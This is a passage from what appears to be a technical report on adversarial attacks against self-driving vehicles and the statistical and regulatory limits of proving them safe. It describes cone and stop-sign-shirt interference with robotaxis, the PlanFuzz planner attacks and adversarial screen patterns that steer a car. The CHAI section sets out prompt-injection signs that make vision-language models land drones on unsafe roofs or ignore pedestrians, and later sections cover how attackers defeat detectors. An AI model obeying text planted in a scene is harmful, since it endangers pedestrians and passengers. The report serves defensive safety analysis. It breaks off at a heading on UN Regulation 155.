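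None of these studies tested a full-size vehicle driving itself with fused sensors. A useful test would use a closed track and the vehicle's own cameras, LiDAR, radar and brakes. The vehicle would approach the altered object from beyond its stopping distance, then repeat the approach with intact and randomly damaged objects for comparison. To test positioning, researchers could feed false positions into a moving vehicle's software without transmitting anything, and record whether its other sensors detected the error before it left its lane.

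Developers could also use their fleets to measure how often two sensors miss the same ordinary obstacle. That would replace the assumed rate of one in a million with a measured rate for normal traffic, but it would not show how often someone could find an object that both sensors miss.

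## Interference with everyday objects and ordinary driving

Cao and colleagues needed detailed knowledge of two detectors to design a traffic cone that both a camera and a LiDAR would miss. Protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis with ordinary cones, which required no knowledge of the software, and other people have trapped the cars by standing in front of them. Such interference usually delays a car rather than causing a crash, and it uses things that cars encounter every day within their operating domain.

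### Cones on bonnets

In early July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet would disable a Waymo or Cruise taxi, according to Taylor's *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (2023). KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reported that the car then stayed there until a technician came to reset it.

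Mission Local followed the group on the night of 8 July. Four people met at about 9.30 pm with cones in their bicycle baskets and reached their third and last car at 10.40. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, Waymo then had about 100 cars on the streets at any time and Cruise had 300 at night. The three cars were therefore less than 1 per cent of the total. In August, California's utilities regulator still approved the expansion the protests opposed, voting 3–1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

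Neither company answered KQED's questions about why a cone disables the cars. One likely reason is that cones normally mark closed parts of the road, and a car cannot drive round one on its own bonnet. The cone may also block a sensor. Earlier that year, Cruise told Fortune (2023) that its cars sometimes "enter a fail state" and pause for long periods because they are meant to be cautious when unsure of the safest path.

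### The stop-sign shirt

In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, stopped Waymo cars by wearing a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign, according to the OECD incident database entry *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024). In his first video he stepped out from behind parked cars, and viewers objected that the car might have stopped for a pedestrian rather than the shirt. He then repeated the test from the pavement, and the car still stopped, Carscoops reported.

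CarExpert adds that the car drove on when Carr walked away or hid the shirt. Hiding the shirt is the better test because he was still standing by the road. This is fairly good evidence that the car responded to the picture on the shirt, but the videos are too few to show how often this works.

The stop sign on the shirt is a phantom, like the one in the video advertisement that stopped a Tesla. A developer can't simply make cars ignore every stop sign that a person wears or holds, because school crossing guards and road workers hold up real ones.

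### Trapped passengers

In January 2026 a man attacked a Waymo carrying passengers and hammered on its windows. Futurism explains that the cars stop when they detect a person very close by. This one drove off only after a crowd had distracted the man and he had moved far enough away. Fulop, one of the passengers, objected to a policy that leaves people trapped during an attack. Hoodline (2026) reports that Waymo called the incident "very unfortunate" but a "rare occurrence", and said its remote staff had stayed on the phone throughout.

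Similar cases have involved less force. *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* (404 Media) describes two men in San Francisco who kept a car from moving by standing in front of it while they asked the passenger for her number. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that vandals left another passenger helpless. It also reports that Waymo cars added to a traffic jam on July 4th, which led San Francisco's mayor to contact the state.

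Waymo completed 15 million trips in 2025, so such attacks are probably rare. But a low rate may only reflect how few people have tried. If 15 people a year tried to trap a car and all of them succeeded, the rate would be one in a million trips, even though the cars had no resistance to the attack.

One person can also change the rate. A man in Denver has thrown eggs at Waymo's cars about 30 times since the company began driverless service there in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. He stops his own car in front of the taxi and puts cones around the taxi "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving", according to a police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). The cars treat the cones as marking an area they must not enter, according to Tangermann's *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping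 Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026).

Denver prosecutors have not filed charges, because they found no damage, but they are still collecting evidence. Waymo says it had to take the cars out of service and pay for cleaning.

Interference can be hard to separate from an ordinary failure. Motor1 reported that someone in Austin put a cone in front of a Waymo that was already blocking a lane. A record of that stop would include both the earlier fault and the prank.

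### Semantic denial of service

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) studied this weakness before the cone protests and named it semantic denial of service, after attacks that flood a website with requests to make it unavailable. The paper defines it as making a vehicle's planner so cautious that the vehicle fails to complete its trip or performs much worse, for example by stopping permanently or giving up a necessary turn. The software keeps running but makes a bad driving decision.

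The PlanFuzz researchers assumed that the attacker could add only ordinary objects to the scene, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or another car. Stopping for a box in the middle of the lane is correct, so they needed a way to identify incorrect stops. They wrote rules, called planning invariants, describing objects that should not change the vehicle's decision, such as boxes entirely off the road. Their program, PlanFuzz, then moved objects around within those rules and searched for arrangements that changed the decision anyway. It measured how close each arrangement came to changing the planner's decision and used that measurement to guide the next attempt.

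PlanFuzz found nine vulnerabilities in three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the vehicle permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop.

One of the nine came from a safety margin. Apollo's planner added a buffer of 0.4 metres beside each stationary obstacle and treated the lane as blocked if the space left was narrower than the car, at 2.11 metres. As an invented example, take a lane 2.8 metres wide with a box standing just outside each edge. The planner calculates

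2.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.0 metres

and stops, although the car would fit with about 34 centimetres to spare on each side. With only one box, 2.4 metres remain and the car drives on. A smaller buffer would fix this case, but it would also bring the car closer to real obstacles whose positions it had measured slightly wrongly. Driving through slowly would be safer than either stopping for good or passing at full speed.

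In simulation and with recorded sensor data, boxes or parked bicycles off the road made a car stop permanently on an empty road or at an empty intersection. In another case, the car gave up a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that was not going to change lanes.

Wan and colleagues had the planners' code, and the planners followed written rules, whereas many newer systems learn to plan from data. The results are therefore weak evidence that roadside boxes would stop a current driverless taxi. But the researchers also describe a video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes near cones that weren't blocking the road. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspected the planner, though Waymo had published no explanation. Remote staff intervened twice and made the problem worse, and a road crew eventually had to come.

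Wan and colleagues accept that the same stops can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can cause them more often and choose the places where they do the most harm, such as a highway ramp or the road in front of a fire station.

This kind of attack can also succeed while the car behaves safely by its developer's definition. Waymo designed its cars to reduce danger by stopping when they cannot continue a trip, which is what the attacker wants. A developer who judged the system only by its crashes could count the trapped car in Denver as a success.

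### Leading a car to the wrong place

An attacker might instead want to divert the car to a different destination. The attack in *Beyond Crash* shows the victim changing patterns on a screen carried by a car about 12 metres ahead. The researchers computed each pattern in advance to make the victim's driving model steer left, right or straight ahead. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim, and software chooses the pattern that should bring the car closest to the attacker's route. If the victim doesn't turn enough, the software switches to a stronger pattern.

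In simulation, the attack succeeded equally often on both driving models tested. Longer routes were harder to attack because the victim vehicle's navigation kept redirecting it toward the planned route.

| Intersections on the route | Successful attacks, both models together |
|---|---|
| One | 25 of 26 |
| Two | 23 of 26 |
| Three | 20 of 26 |

The victim's driving looked much like the same model's normal driving. In tests with one model, the victim ran no red lights, but it violated two of five stop signs by stopping behind the attacker's car and not stopping again at the line. It braked hard less than half as often as it did without an attack, though that is a low standard because the model averaged 97 hard brakes in normal driving.

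The physical test used a small model car indoors, with a phone as the screen. The researchers programmed the car to go straight, and the patterns turned its wheels left and right as intended. In one room, the steering angle averaged about 20 degrees left with the left pattern and 13 degrees right with the right pattern. This is evidence that the patterns can steer a physical vehicle, but the test did not include leading one through traffic to a destination.

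The attacker drives normally, but mainly to keep the screen in view. The patterns on the screen change the other car's steering, and they are as artificial as optimised stickers. A monitor might detect them, because brightness changed about ten times as sharply within the pattern as in the background, even after a filter had smoothed the image. A car could also compare its position with its planned route. *Beyond Crash* cites earlier work in which an attacking vehicle caused unsafe behaviour through plausible driving alone. A monitor that examined images would have less to detect in that kind of attack.

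### Signs that give instructions

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers have begun to use such models to choose actions for vehicles and drones, partly because they can interpret unusual scenes. They can also process text within images, so a sign in the scene can act as an instruction.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs that people could also read. The attacker could query the target model and knew its written instructions, but not its internal parameters. A second language model proposed wordings and revised them based on which ones failed. A search program then chose the wording and colours that worked best across several pictures of a scene.

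The researchers tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5, a smaller model whose parameters are public. In the drone tasks, the signs were meant to make the drone land on an unsafe roof or follow another car instead of a police car. The driving task used DriveLM, a system that queries a model about camera images before choosing an action. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's intended answer on images not used in the search.

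| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Choosing a driving action | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

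The signs had a much larger effect on GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better ability to read text, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. In one robot-car test, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the collision risk but still directed the car forward because the sign suggested it was safe. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked.

A sign reading "Proceed" made the driving system ignore pedestrians only after the researchers changed its colours. In the landing task, choosing the colours raised GPT-4o's error rate from 25.5 per cent with wording alone to 72.8 per cent on the pictures used in the search. In the police-car task, the increase was smaller, from 86.5 to 92 per cent.

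These results are good evidence that general-purpose models can mistake text in a scene for an instruction, but weak evidence about vehicles on sale. The researchers used the models without training them for driving or flying, and GPT-4o is now an old model. For the robot car, they scored the models' answers to photographs from its camera, but they ran the landing task as a closed-loop simulation. In that simulation, a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92 per cent of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the safe roof.

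Removing all text from the camera image would stop the attack, but the vehicle would miss genuine instructions from road workers. Checking who wrote a sign is impractical on a public street. Burbano and colleagues argue that the vehicle instead has to judge whether an instruction suits the situation. For example, it could refuse any sign that told it to drive towards a pedestrian, but a false detour sign would be harder to reject.

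### Normal inputs, chosen deliberately

The screen in *Beyond Crash* and the coloured signs in *CHAI* contain features that an attacker optimised, and a cone on a bonnet is in an unusual place. But in most of the other cases, the car detects only things it regularly encounters, such as cones on the road, people beside the door and boxes near the kerb. The attacker chooses only where, when and how often these appear, so a monitor for unusual inputs has nothing to detect.

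A car trapped by an attacker may record the same sensor data as a car that has stopped correctly. Road workers and the man in Denver can put the same cones in the same positions for different reasons. Making cars more willing to drive past cones would help passengers trapped by an attacker but put road workers at greater risk. Waymo's cars have already failed to stop when they should have, driving into construction zones on California's freeways.

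A series of incidents can reveal a pattern that a single incident does not. For example, a Waymo investigator reported seven of the Denver attacks to the police together because the same man appeared to be responsible for all of them.

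## Can statistical evidence from the operating domain cover an attacker?

A developer whose cars have passed millions of signs without a failure has strong evidence about the next ordinary sign. But one step in the probability argument behind that evidence fails when an attacker chooses the sign. Researchers have proposed several ways to repair the argument, but each replaces the failed step with an assumption about the attacker, and some of these assumptions are as hard to check as the original claim.

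### What a clean test record proves

Let P be the distribution of inputs in the operating domain, such as camera views of signs, with each kind of view as common as it is in ordinary driving. R_P is the system's true failure rate on inputs from P. The developer cannot observe R_P directly, so they test m inputs and record R̂, the share on which the system fails.

If the m inputs are independent draws from P, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how misleading that share can be. The probability that R_P exceeds R̂ by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives the ordinary claim. With confidence 1 − δ,

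R_P ≤ R̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

With 10,000 signs and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the last term is about 1.2 percentage points.

A record with no failures supports a tighter claim. If the true failure rate is p, all m inputs pass with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, or roughly e^(−pm). That probability falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/m, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So in the earlier example of a camera and a LiDAR, claiming fewer than one miss in a million took about three million test obstacles without a miss.

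To apply such a claim to the next sign, the developer has to assume that the sign also comes from P. This assumption fails when an attacker has chosen the sign, because R_P can be below one in a million while the failure rate on that sign is close to one. Ruling this out would require showing that no failing input exists, which no finite number of passed tests can do. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it.

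A model's accuracy on ordinary data can reveal little about how it will perform under attack. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested three models that predict a car's path through a junction. The models ran on live data from an Audi but did not steer it. On unaltered data, all three had average errors below 8 centimetres. When the researchers adjusted the input numbers to make the error as large as possible, the predicted end point was wrong by up to about 8 metres.

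The test was generous to the attacker, who could change the numbers inside the computer directly instead of altering the scene. The attacker could also change every number by up to 0.05, whatever it measured. A change of 0.05 is trivial for a distance in metres, but if the software measures curvature in units of 1/metre, it turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres.

### When the inputs change

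Let Q be the distribution of inputs that a car actually meets, including any that someone has tampered with. A simple bound connects the two failure rates:

R_Q ≤ R_P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. One of the definitions in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) is the smallest share of inputs that one would have to change to turn P into Q.

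To prove the bound, we produce an input from Q by drawing one from P and then changing it with probability TV(P, Q). The result can fail only if the original input would have failed or was changed. These events have probabilities R_P and TV(P, Q), so the probability of failure is at most R_P + TV(P, Q). Goldwasser and colleagues use the same argument for a related bound.

The bound is useful when the shift is small. If a city gives one sign in 1,000 a new design, the failure rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. But at a junction with a patched stop sign, every car meets an input that almost never occurs under P. TV(P, Q) is then close to 1, so the bound allows a failure rate of up to about 100 per cent.

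Goldwasser and colleagues also give a bound that depends on how much more common an input has become. Applied to failures, it means that inputs at most Λ times as common under Q as under P add at most Λ × R_P to the failure rate under Q. For example, if R_P is one in a million and fog is 20 times as common in a new city as it was in testing, failures in fog can affect at most 20 inputs in a million.

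Suppose that P produces a view of a patched sign once in a billion inputs, while every car at the junction sees one. Λ is then a billion and the bound is 1,000, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Engineers can lower Λ for fog by testing in more fog, but they cannot lower it this way for a pattern that nobody has computed yet.

### One altered sign in 300,000

Most signs are genuine even in a city with an active attacker, so a developer might hope that attacks barely affect the average. Suppose that the system fails on one ordinary sign in a million and on 30 per cent of attacked signs, and that a share a of all the signs it meets are under attack. The overall failure rate is

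R_Q = (1 − a) × 10⁻⁶ + a × 0.3

Attacks cause as many failures as everything else when a × 0.3 is about 10⁻⁶, which is when a is about one in 300,000.

| Share of signs under attack | Ordinary failures per million signs | Failures from attacks per million signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 million | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 3 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 300,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 1 | 10 |

A fleet of a million cars that each pass 50 signs a day would have about 50 ordinary failures a day. If 167 of those cars passed the same altered stop sign each day, that sign alone would cause another 50.

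The 30 per cent is an assumption, and changing it changes the break-even point. In the tests on commercial cars, published patterns hid real signs in 6.67 per cent of combinations, and posters made false signs appear in 97 per cent of runs. At the first rate, attacks would cause as many failures as ordinary errors do if one sign in 67,000 were attacked. At the second, one in 970,000 would be enough. Those tests recorded what the cars displayed, so the rates for dangerous driving could be lower.

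### Why past attacks do not give the rate

The fleet in the example could quickly measure how often attacks happened in the past. By the 3/m rule, about 900,000 signs with no attack among them would support a claim that the rate was below one in 300,000, and the fleet passes that many signs in 26 minutes. But its logs would have to reveal attacks, and a stop sign that the car never detected may leave no entry.

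Even a perfect log describes only the attackers of the past. As a simple model, a person attacks when

s × V > C

where s is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to them, and C is the cost, including the risk of arrest. All three can change quickly. When San Francisco protesters published a video of a cone disabling a driverless taxi, they lowered the cost for everyone who watched it.

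Defences also change the rate of attacks. If a filter cuts the success of a sticker from 30 to 3 per cent, failures fall by a factor of ten only if attackers keep using stickers at the same rate. Some may give up, which would reduce failures further, but others may switch methods. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that someone who wanted to cause a crash would find it easier to knock the stop sign over or put a bag over it. Both methods work in any light and require no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so developers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

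That is a good reason not to spend the whole security budget on subtle patterns. Ignoring them is harder to justify, because a small sticker may stay up for months, whereas people notice a fallen sign and put it back up.

Burglary is deliberate, but insurers can estimate its rate from past claims because many burglars act independently and their opportunities change slowly. A newly discovered flaw in one car's software has no record of past attacks, and a few people may carry out every attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* reports that developers of statistical malware detectors often assume a motivated attacker can fool the detector, and use it where attackers have little to gain by trying. Cybersecurity standards for vehicles avoid having to estimate how often attacks happen by rating how feasible an attack is.

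The average also doesn't show whether cars are likely to fail together. Suppose that 100 cars pass an altered sign and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing it, so the expected number of misses is 30. If the cars fail independently, the number will rarely be outside the range from 20 to 40. If all 100 run the same software and respond identically, there is a 30 per cent chance that every one of them misses it and a 70 per cent chance that none does.

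The tests on commercial cars were closer to the second case, because each combination of car and pattern gave the same result every time. But once somebody has found the cause of a shared flaw, the developer can repair the whole fleet with one software update.

### Worst-case bounds over many distributions

A developer who cannot know Q can try to prove a result for every Q within some distance of P. Aolaritei and colleagues do this for conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set a margin with a chosen reliability. For example, a planner might need a margin around a pedestrian's predicted position that is large enough 95 per cent of the time. Standard conformal prediction sets this margin at roughly the 95th percentile of the errors in recorded cases, which works only if the new case comes from the same distribution as those cases.

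The robust version allows every input to move by a small distance ε and a share ρ of the inputs to change to anything. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the method to safe planning, shows that the margin then grows because the percentile rises by ρ and the planner adds the largest change in error that a movement of ε could cause. If ρ is 2 per cent, a planner that used the 95th percentile now uses the 97th and adds that amount.

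This is an improvement for attacks, because ρ covers inputs that P never produces. Bounds based on f-divergences, another common family of worst-case bounds, exclude such inputs. But if ρ reaches 5 per cent in this example, the planner needs the 100th percentile, and no margin computed from recorded errors is certain to be large enough.

A system that may fail only once in a million cases reaches its limit at a much smaller ρ, one in a million. Its developer would have to know that attackers tamper with fewer inputs than that, so the guarantee still depends on knowing the attack rate. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so it can hold for the fleet even if every car at one junction meets a tampered sign. Even a small change to an input can sharply increase a neural network's error.

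### Certified defences against patches

A certified defence assumes a limit on the size of the attacker's pattern, but nothing about how often attacks happen or how the attacker chooses the pattern. If the attacker controls one small square of an image, a mask that covers this square removes everything the attacker added. The defender does not know where the square is, so they try masks in many positions.

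PatchCleanser, a leading defence from 2022, masks an image in two rounds. Suppose the network labels a clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If someone then adds a patch, one of the masks will cover it, and with that mask in place no second mask changes the label. If the first mask misses the patch and the network gives a false label, some second mask will cover the patch and restore the true label. The defence can therefore find the true label by searching for a first mask whose label no second mask changes. This proof holds for any pattern on the patch, including one designed by an attacker who knows the defence.

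*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two rounds with one, which needs far fewer runs of the network. The table shows results on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, using the same type of network. The network classified 84.8 per cent of clean images correctly without a defence, and close to 84 per cent with either defence.

| Patch size, share of image | Certified correct, PatchCleanser | Certified correct, CertMask |
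|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% | 77.6% |
| 2% | 62.1% | 75.5% |
| 3% | 59.0% | 74.0% |

PatchCleanser's lower figures are safer to rely on than CertMask's, because CertMask's rule for choosing a label seems to leave a gap. CertMask arranges its masks so that a fixed number of them, k, cover any patch. If the masked images give different labels and one label appears exactly k times, the defence returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. If the k masks covering the patch give the true label and one other mask does too, the true label appears k + 1 times, and the defence returns the false label that the remaining masks produce.

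Both sets of figures also describe clean images, but a car on the road has to decide whether to trust an image that may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, proved that earlier masking defences can never certify an image whose patch fools the network, even when they recover the right label. Their method, MRCert, applies up to four masks at once and uses different rules for clean and patched images.

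The defence MRCert was tested on 500 ImageNet photographs attacked with patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5 per cent of the image. Among the photographs where the patch fooled the undefended network, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1 per cent. With patches 32 pixels wide, the figure was 24.8 per cent. An earlier defence, PatchCURE, scored zero in both tests. On an easier set with ten categories, MRCert reached 88.1 and 80.2 per cent.

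Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. A car at 60 km/h travels about 40 metres in that time. Faster hardware would shorten this, and a car needs to distinguish far fewer kinds of sign than ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

The limit on patch size is harder to overcome. In an image from a camera with 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and a 60-degree field of view, a stop sign 75 centimetres wide and 30 metres away is about 42 pixels across and fills less than 0.1 per cent of the image. A mask large enough for a 1 per cent patch could cover the whole sign, making it impossible for the network to read.

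The car could first crop the image around the sign, as Eykholt and colleagues did by hand. The sign would then be large enough to survive a mask, but a sticker over a quarter of its face would far exceed the 3 per cent limit, and a poster over the whole face would leave nothing to recover. The certificates in these tests are valuable against a small sticker, but they cover only a single patch, and the best-known stop-sign attack used several stickers.

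A weaker kind of certificate guarantees only a warning when a patch is present, not the correct label. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that such defences must often use their fallback. For a car, the fallback may be to slow down or stop, which is what some attackers want.

### Declining to answer

Goldwasser and colleagues removed the limit on the attacker's changes. A learner trains a classifier h on labelled examples from P, and an adversary who knows everything about h then supplies any test inputs. The learner sees the whole batch without labels before deciding which inputs to classify and which to reject.

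Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches for another classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects the inputs where the two disagree, then repeats the search until it finds no such classifier. If h were still wrong on many of the remaining inputs, the true rule would be such a classifier, since it fits the training data and disagrees with h wherever h is wrong. The search would have found the true rule or another classifier at least as good, so it could not have stopped.

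The guarantee is remarkable because it places no restriction on the test inputs. With n training examples, n test inputs and confidence 1 − δ, both the share of test inputs that the algorithm gets wrong and the share of ordinary inputs it rejects are at most

√( (2d/n) × log₂(2n) ) + (1/n) × log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the possible rules are. Rules that compare a weighted sum of nine measurements with a threshold have d = 10.

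Even for such a simple rule, a million training examples and a million test inputs give a bound of about 2 per cent, so the algorithm could make 20,000 errors in the test batch and still meet its guarantee. This is useful against a spammer who sends the same deceptive picture thousands of times, but an attacker who needs one car to miss one sign needs only one of those errors. Better algorithms cannot fix this, because Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some classes of rules, any method needs training and test sets of order d/ε² to reach an error of ε. For d = 10 and an error of one in a million, that is about ten trillion inputs of each kind.

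The theory also assumes that the correct answers follow the same rule in training and in service, which is reasonable for traffic signs, and that the learner's class of rules contains that rule. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections much below √η. Even if the best rule is wrong on only one input in a million, the guaranteed rate cannot be much below one in a thousand.

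The guarantee also doesn't limit how many attacked inputs the car rejects, so an attacker could make it stop repeatedly. A follow-up, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), argues for accepting such rejections. Its algorithms are not robust to small changes in an input, but they may at least reject the altered input instead of misclassifying it.

A car approaching a junction also can't realistically see a batch of test inputs in advance, though a fleet operator could run the search overnight on the day's images. That would not protect the first cars to pass an altered sign, but it might find the sign by morning.

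In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (May 2026) compared the computational difficulty of learning with algorithms that reject single inputs and with algorithms that may reject the whole test set. They proved that the two tasks are equally hard in general, although the second seems easier. Without assumptions about the training data, both are at least as hard as a learning problem that had no known efficient solution when they wrote, even for weighted-sum rules.

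They also showed that an efficient algorithm does exist for these rules if the learner can request correct labels for inputs of its choice during training. A developer could do something similar by rendering unusual signs and labelling them. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) instead gives efficient algorithms for rules that simple polynomials approximate closely from above and below on the training data. Nobody has shown that a car's neural network meets a condition like this.

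*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to a sequence of actions. The system follows one driving policy, compares it with a small set of other policies, all consistent with the same expert demonstrations, and stops at the first disagreement. To choose the other policies, it needs recordings of an expert driving in the new environment, such as dashcam footage from another city, but the recordings need not include the expert's actions.

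This suits a car that moves from dry roads to snow, which is close to Goel and colleagues' example. It suits an attack less well, because the recordings would have to include drives past the tampered sign. Goel and colleagues also count only harm that arises before the car stops, so a car that halts in a fast lane because of a false sign would score well. A developer would therefore need a separate argument that stopping is safe.

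### Monitoring in service

A drift detector compares recent inputs with earlier ones and raises an alarm when the two sets differ. It can work well for slow changes such as worn paint, but it needs too much data to detect rare attacks.

Suppose that a monitor flags every attacked sign and 1 per cent of ordinary signs as unusual. At the break-even rate of one attack in 300,000 signs, attacks raise the flagged share from 1 per cent to about 1.00033 per cent. The operator needs data from nearly 8 billion signs to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting this rise, with the chance of a false alarm held at 5 per cent. The fleet of a million cars would take about five months to pass that many signs, and attacks would have caused almost 8,000 failures by then.

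The same test helps little with a single image. Klivans and colleagues use the argument that a test needing m inputs to tell two distributions apart guarantees an advantage over guessing of only about 1/m on one input. Their method can combine many such weak tests into a strong one, but only by using more samples from the changed distribution, and an attacker may need only one success.

Grouping the data by place helps much more. If each car's monitor independently flags 1 per cent of ordinary signs, three cars in a row will flag the same ordinary sign about once in a million times. An operator who investigates every run of three flags could find a permanently altered sign after three cars. Low sun or a dirty sign could also produce a run, but sending someone to check costs little. The method fails against attacks that last a few seconds or are designed to avoid being flagged.

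An attacker who can compute a pattern that fools a classifier can add a detector's alarm score to the calculation and search for a pattern that defeats both. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work from 2017 that bypassed all ten detection methods it examined. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* counts 18 proposed defences that later tests found weaker than originally reported. A detector's test results against attackers who ignore it are therefore poor evidence of how well it will perform against attackers who have studied it.

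The detector in *AD²* is a recent example of strong results under narrow conditions. It compares images from three overlapping cameras and from two successive moments, because interference with a camera often makes these images inconsistent. The researchers trained it to recognise three attacks: blur like that produced when sound waves disturb a camera's stabiliser, coloured strips from electromagnetic interference, and small digital changes that create ghost objects.

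They first showed in simulation why such a detector would be useful. When they blurred the camera images about twice a second, the driving score of one model, Transfuser, fell from 100 to 36. Continuous blur reduced it to nearly zero. These scores come from a single route and are erratic. A second model, Interfuser, scored 74 without an attack but 100 under some of the interference.

The detector then classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 without an attack. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds, fast enough for a moving car. By the 3/m rule, no false alarms in 1,780 samples supports a false-alarm rate below about one in 600. A car that runs the check 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour, so the result is compatible with up to about 120 false alarms an hour. This limit assumes independent samples, but the test images were taken one second apart on a single simulated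 route.

The training and test sets also contained the same three kinds of attack. The researchers tried two methods that learn only from normal images, which is closer to the problem of detecting an unfamiliar attack. Both detected the blur, but neither could separate the ghost-object images from normal ones.

*AD²* states that its attackers did not know about the detector, and it leaves tests on real vehicles to future work. It argues that an attacker would struggle to evade the detector because this would take very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns in a noisy environment. That argument is plausible for those attacks, but it does not apply to stickers. A patched stop sign is a real object, so it looks consistent across overlapping cameras and successive images, and the detector has no inconsistency to find.

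## How standards and vehicle law divide the responsibility

A clean test record is little evidence that a car will detect a stop sign someone has altered to defeat its detector, but somebody still has to decide whether a car that may encounter such a sign is safe enough to sell. Suppose a driverless taxi in a European city drives through a junction because it fails to detect a stop sign bearing a few stickers computed to defeat its detector. Its developer will probably have followed two voluntary standards, one for safety and one for cybersecurity, and an approval authority will have checked the vehicle against United Nations and EU regulations. Several of these standards and regulations could cover the altered sign, but a developer could interpret each as leaving the problem to another.

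### The sign under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), excludes "cybersecurity threats", but its list of definitions does not include that phrase. A table in its introduction matches causes of hazards to the standards that cover them. The altered sign fits at least four rows, some better than others.

| Cause of the hazard | Standards that cover it | How the altered sign fits |
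|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms | ISO 21448 | The detector misses a sign that people can still read |
| Impact from the surroundings, including passive infrastructure | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 (electrical and electronic faults) and others | The sign is part of the road |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road participants | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 | A passer-by has tampered with the sign |
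| Attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities | ISO/SAE 21434 | The attacker chose a pattern that exploits a weakness in the detector |

Misuse is the category that fits physical manipulation least well. ISO defines misuse as using the system in a way the manufacturer did not intend, but a person who puts stickers on a sign is not using the car. The definition also excludes use "with the intention to cause harm".

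The argument for treating the sign as a safety problem rests on the definition of a triggering condition, which covers anything that exposes a weakness in the system, regardless of why it arose. If a shopkeeper's advertisement covered the same part of the sign and caused the same miss, the developer would have to address it under ISO 21448. The standard gives uncommon road signs as an example of something a specification may have overlooked. In both cases the detector already had the weakness, and the car cannot distinguish an accidental obstruction from an attack.

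The first argument for treating physical manipulation as a security problem is that the exclusion in ISO 21448 would have little effect if it did not cover a deliberate attack on a known weakness. The standard also judges a system by accident rates and test hours, which provide almost no information about a computed pattern. Experts were disputing a similar boundary when they said that the lane-sticker test on a Tesla fell outside the accepted scope of attacks on autonomous vehicles.

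Both readings are reasonable, and they are compatible if the two standards cover different parts of the problem. The safety team can test how the detector handles partly covered signs, whoever covered them, while the security team estimates how easily someone could find the worst pattern. But each team may wrongly assume the other has dealt with the problem. ISO 21448 has separate procedures for known and unknown scenarios. Once researchers have published an attack, a safety team can test it directly and has little excuse for treating it as unknown.

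### The sign under UN Regulation 155

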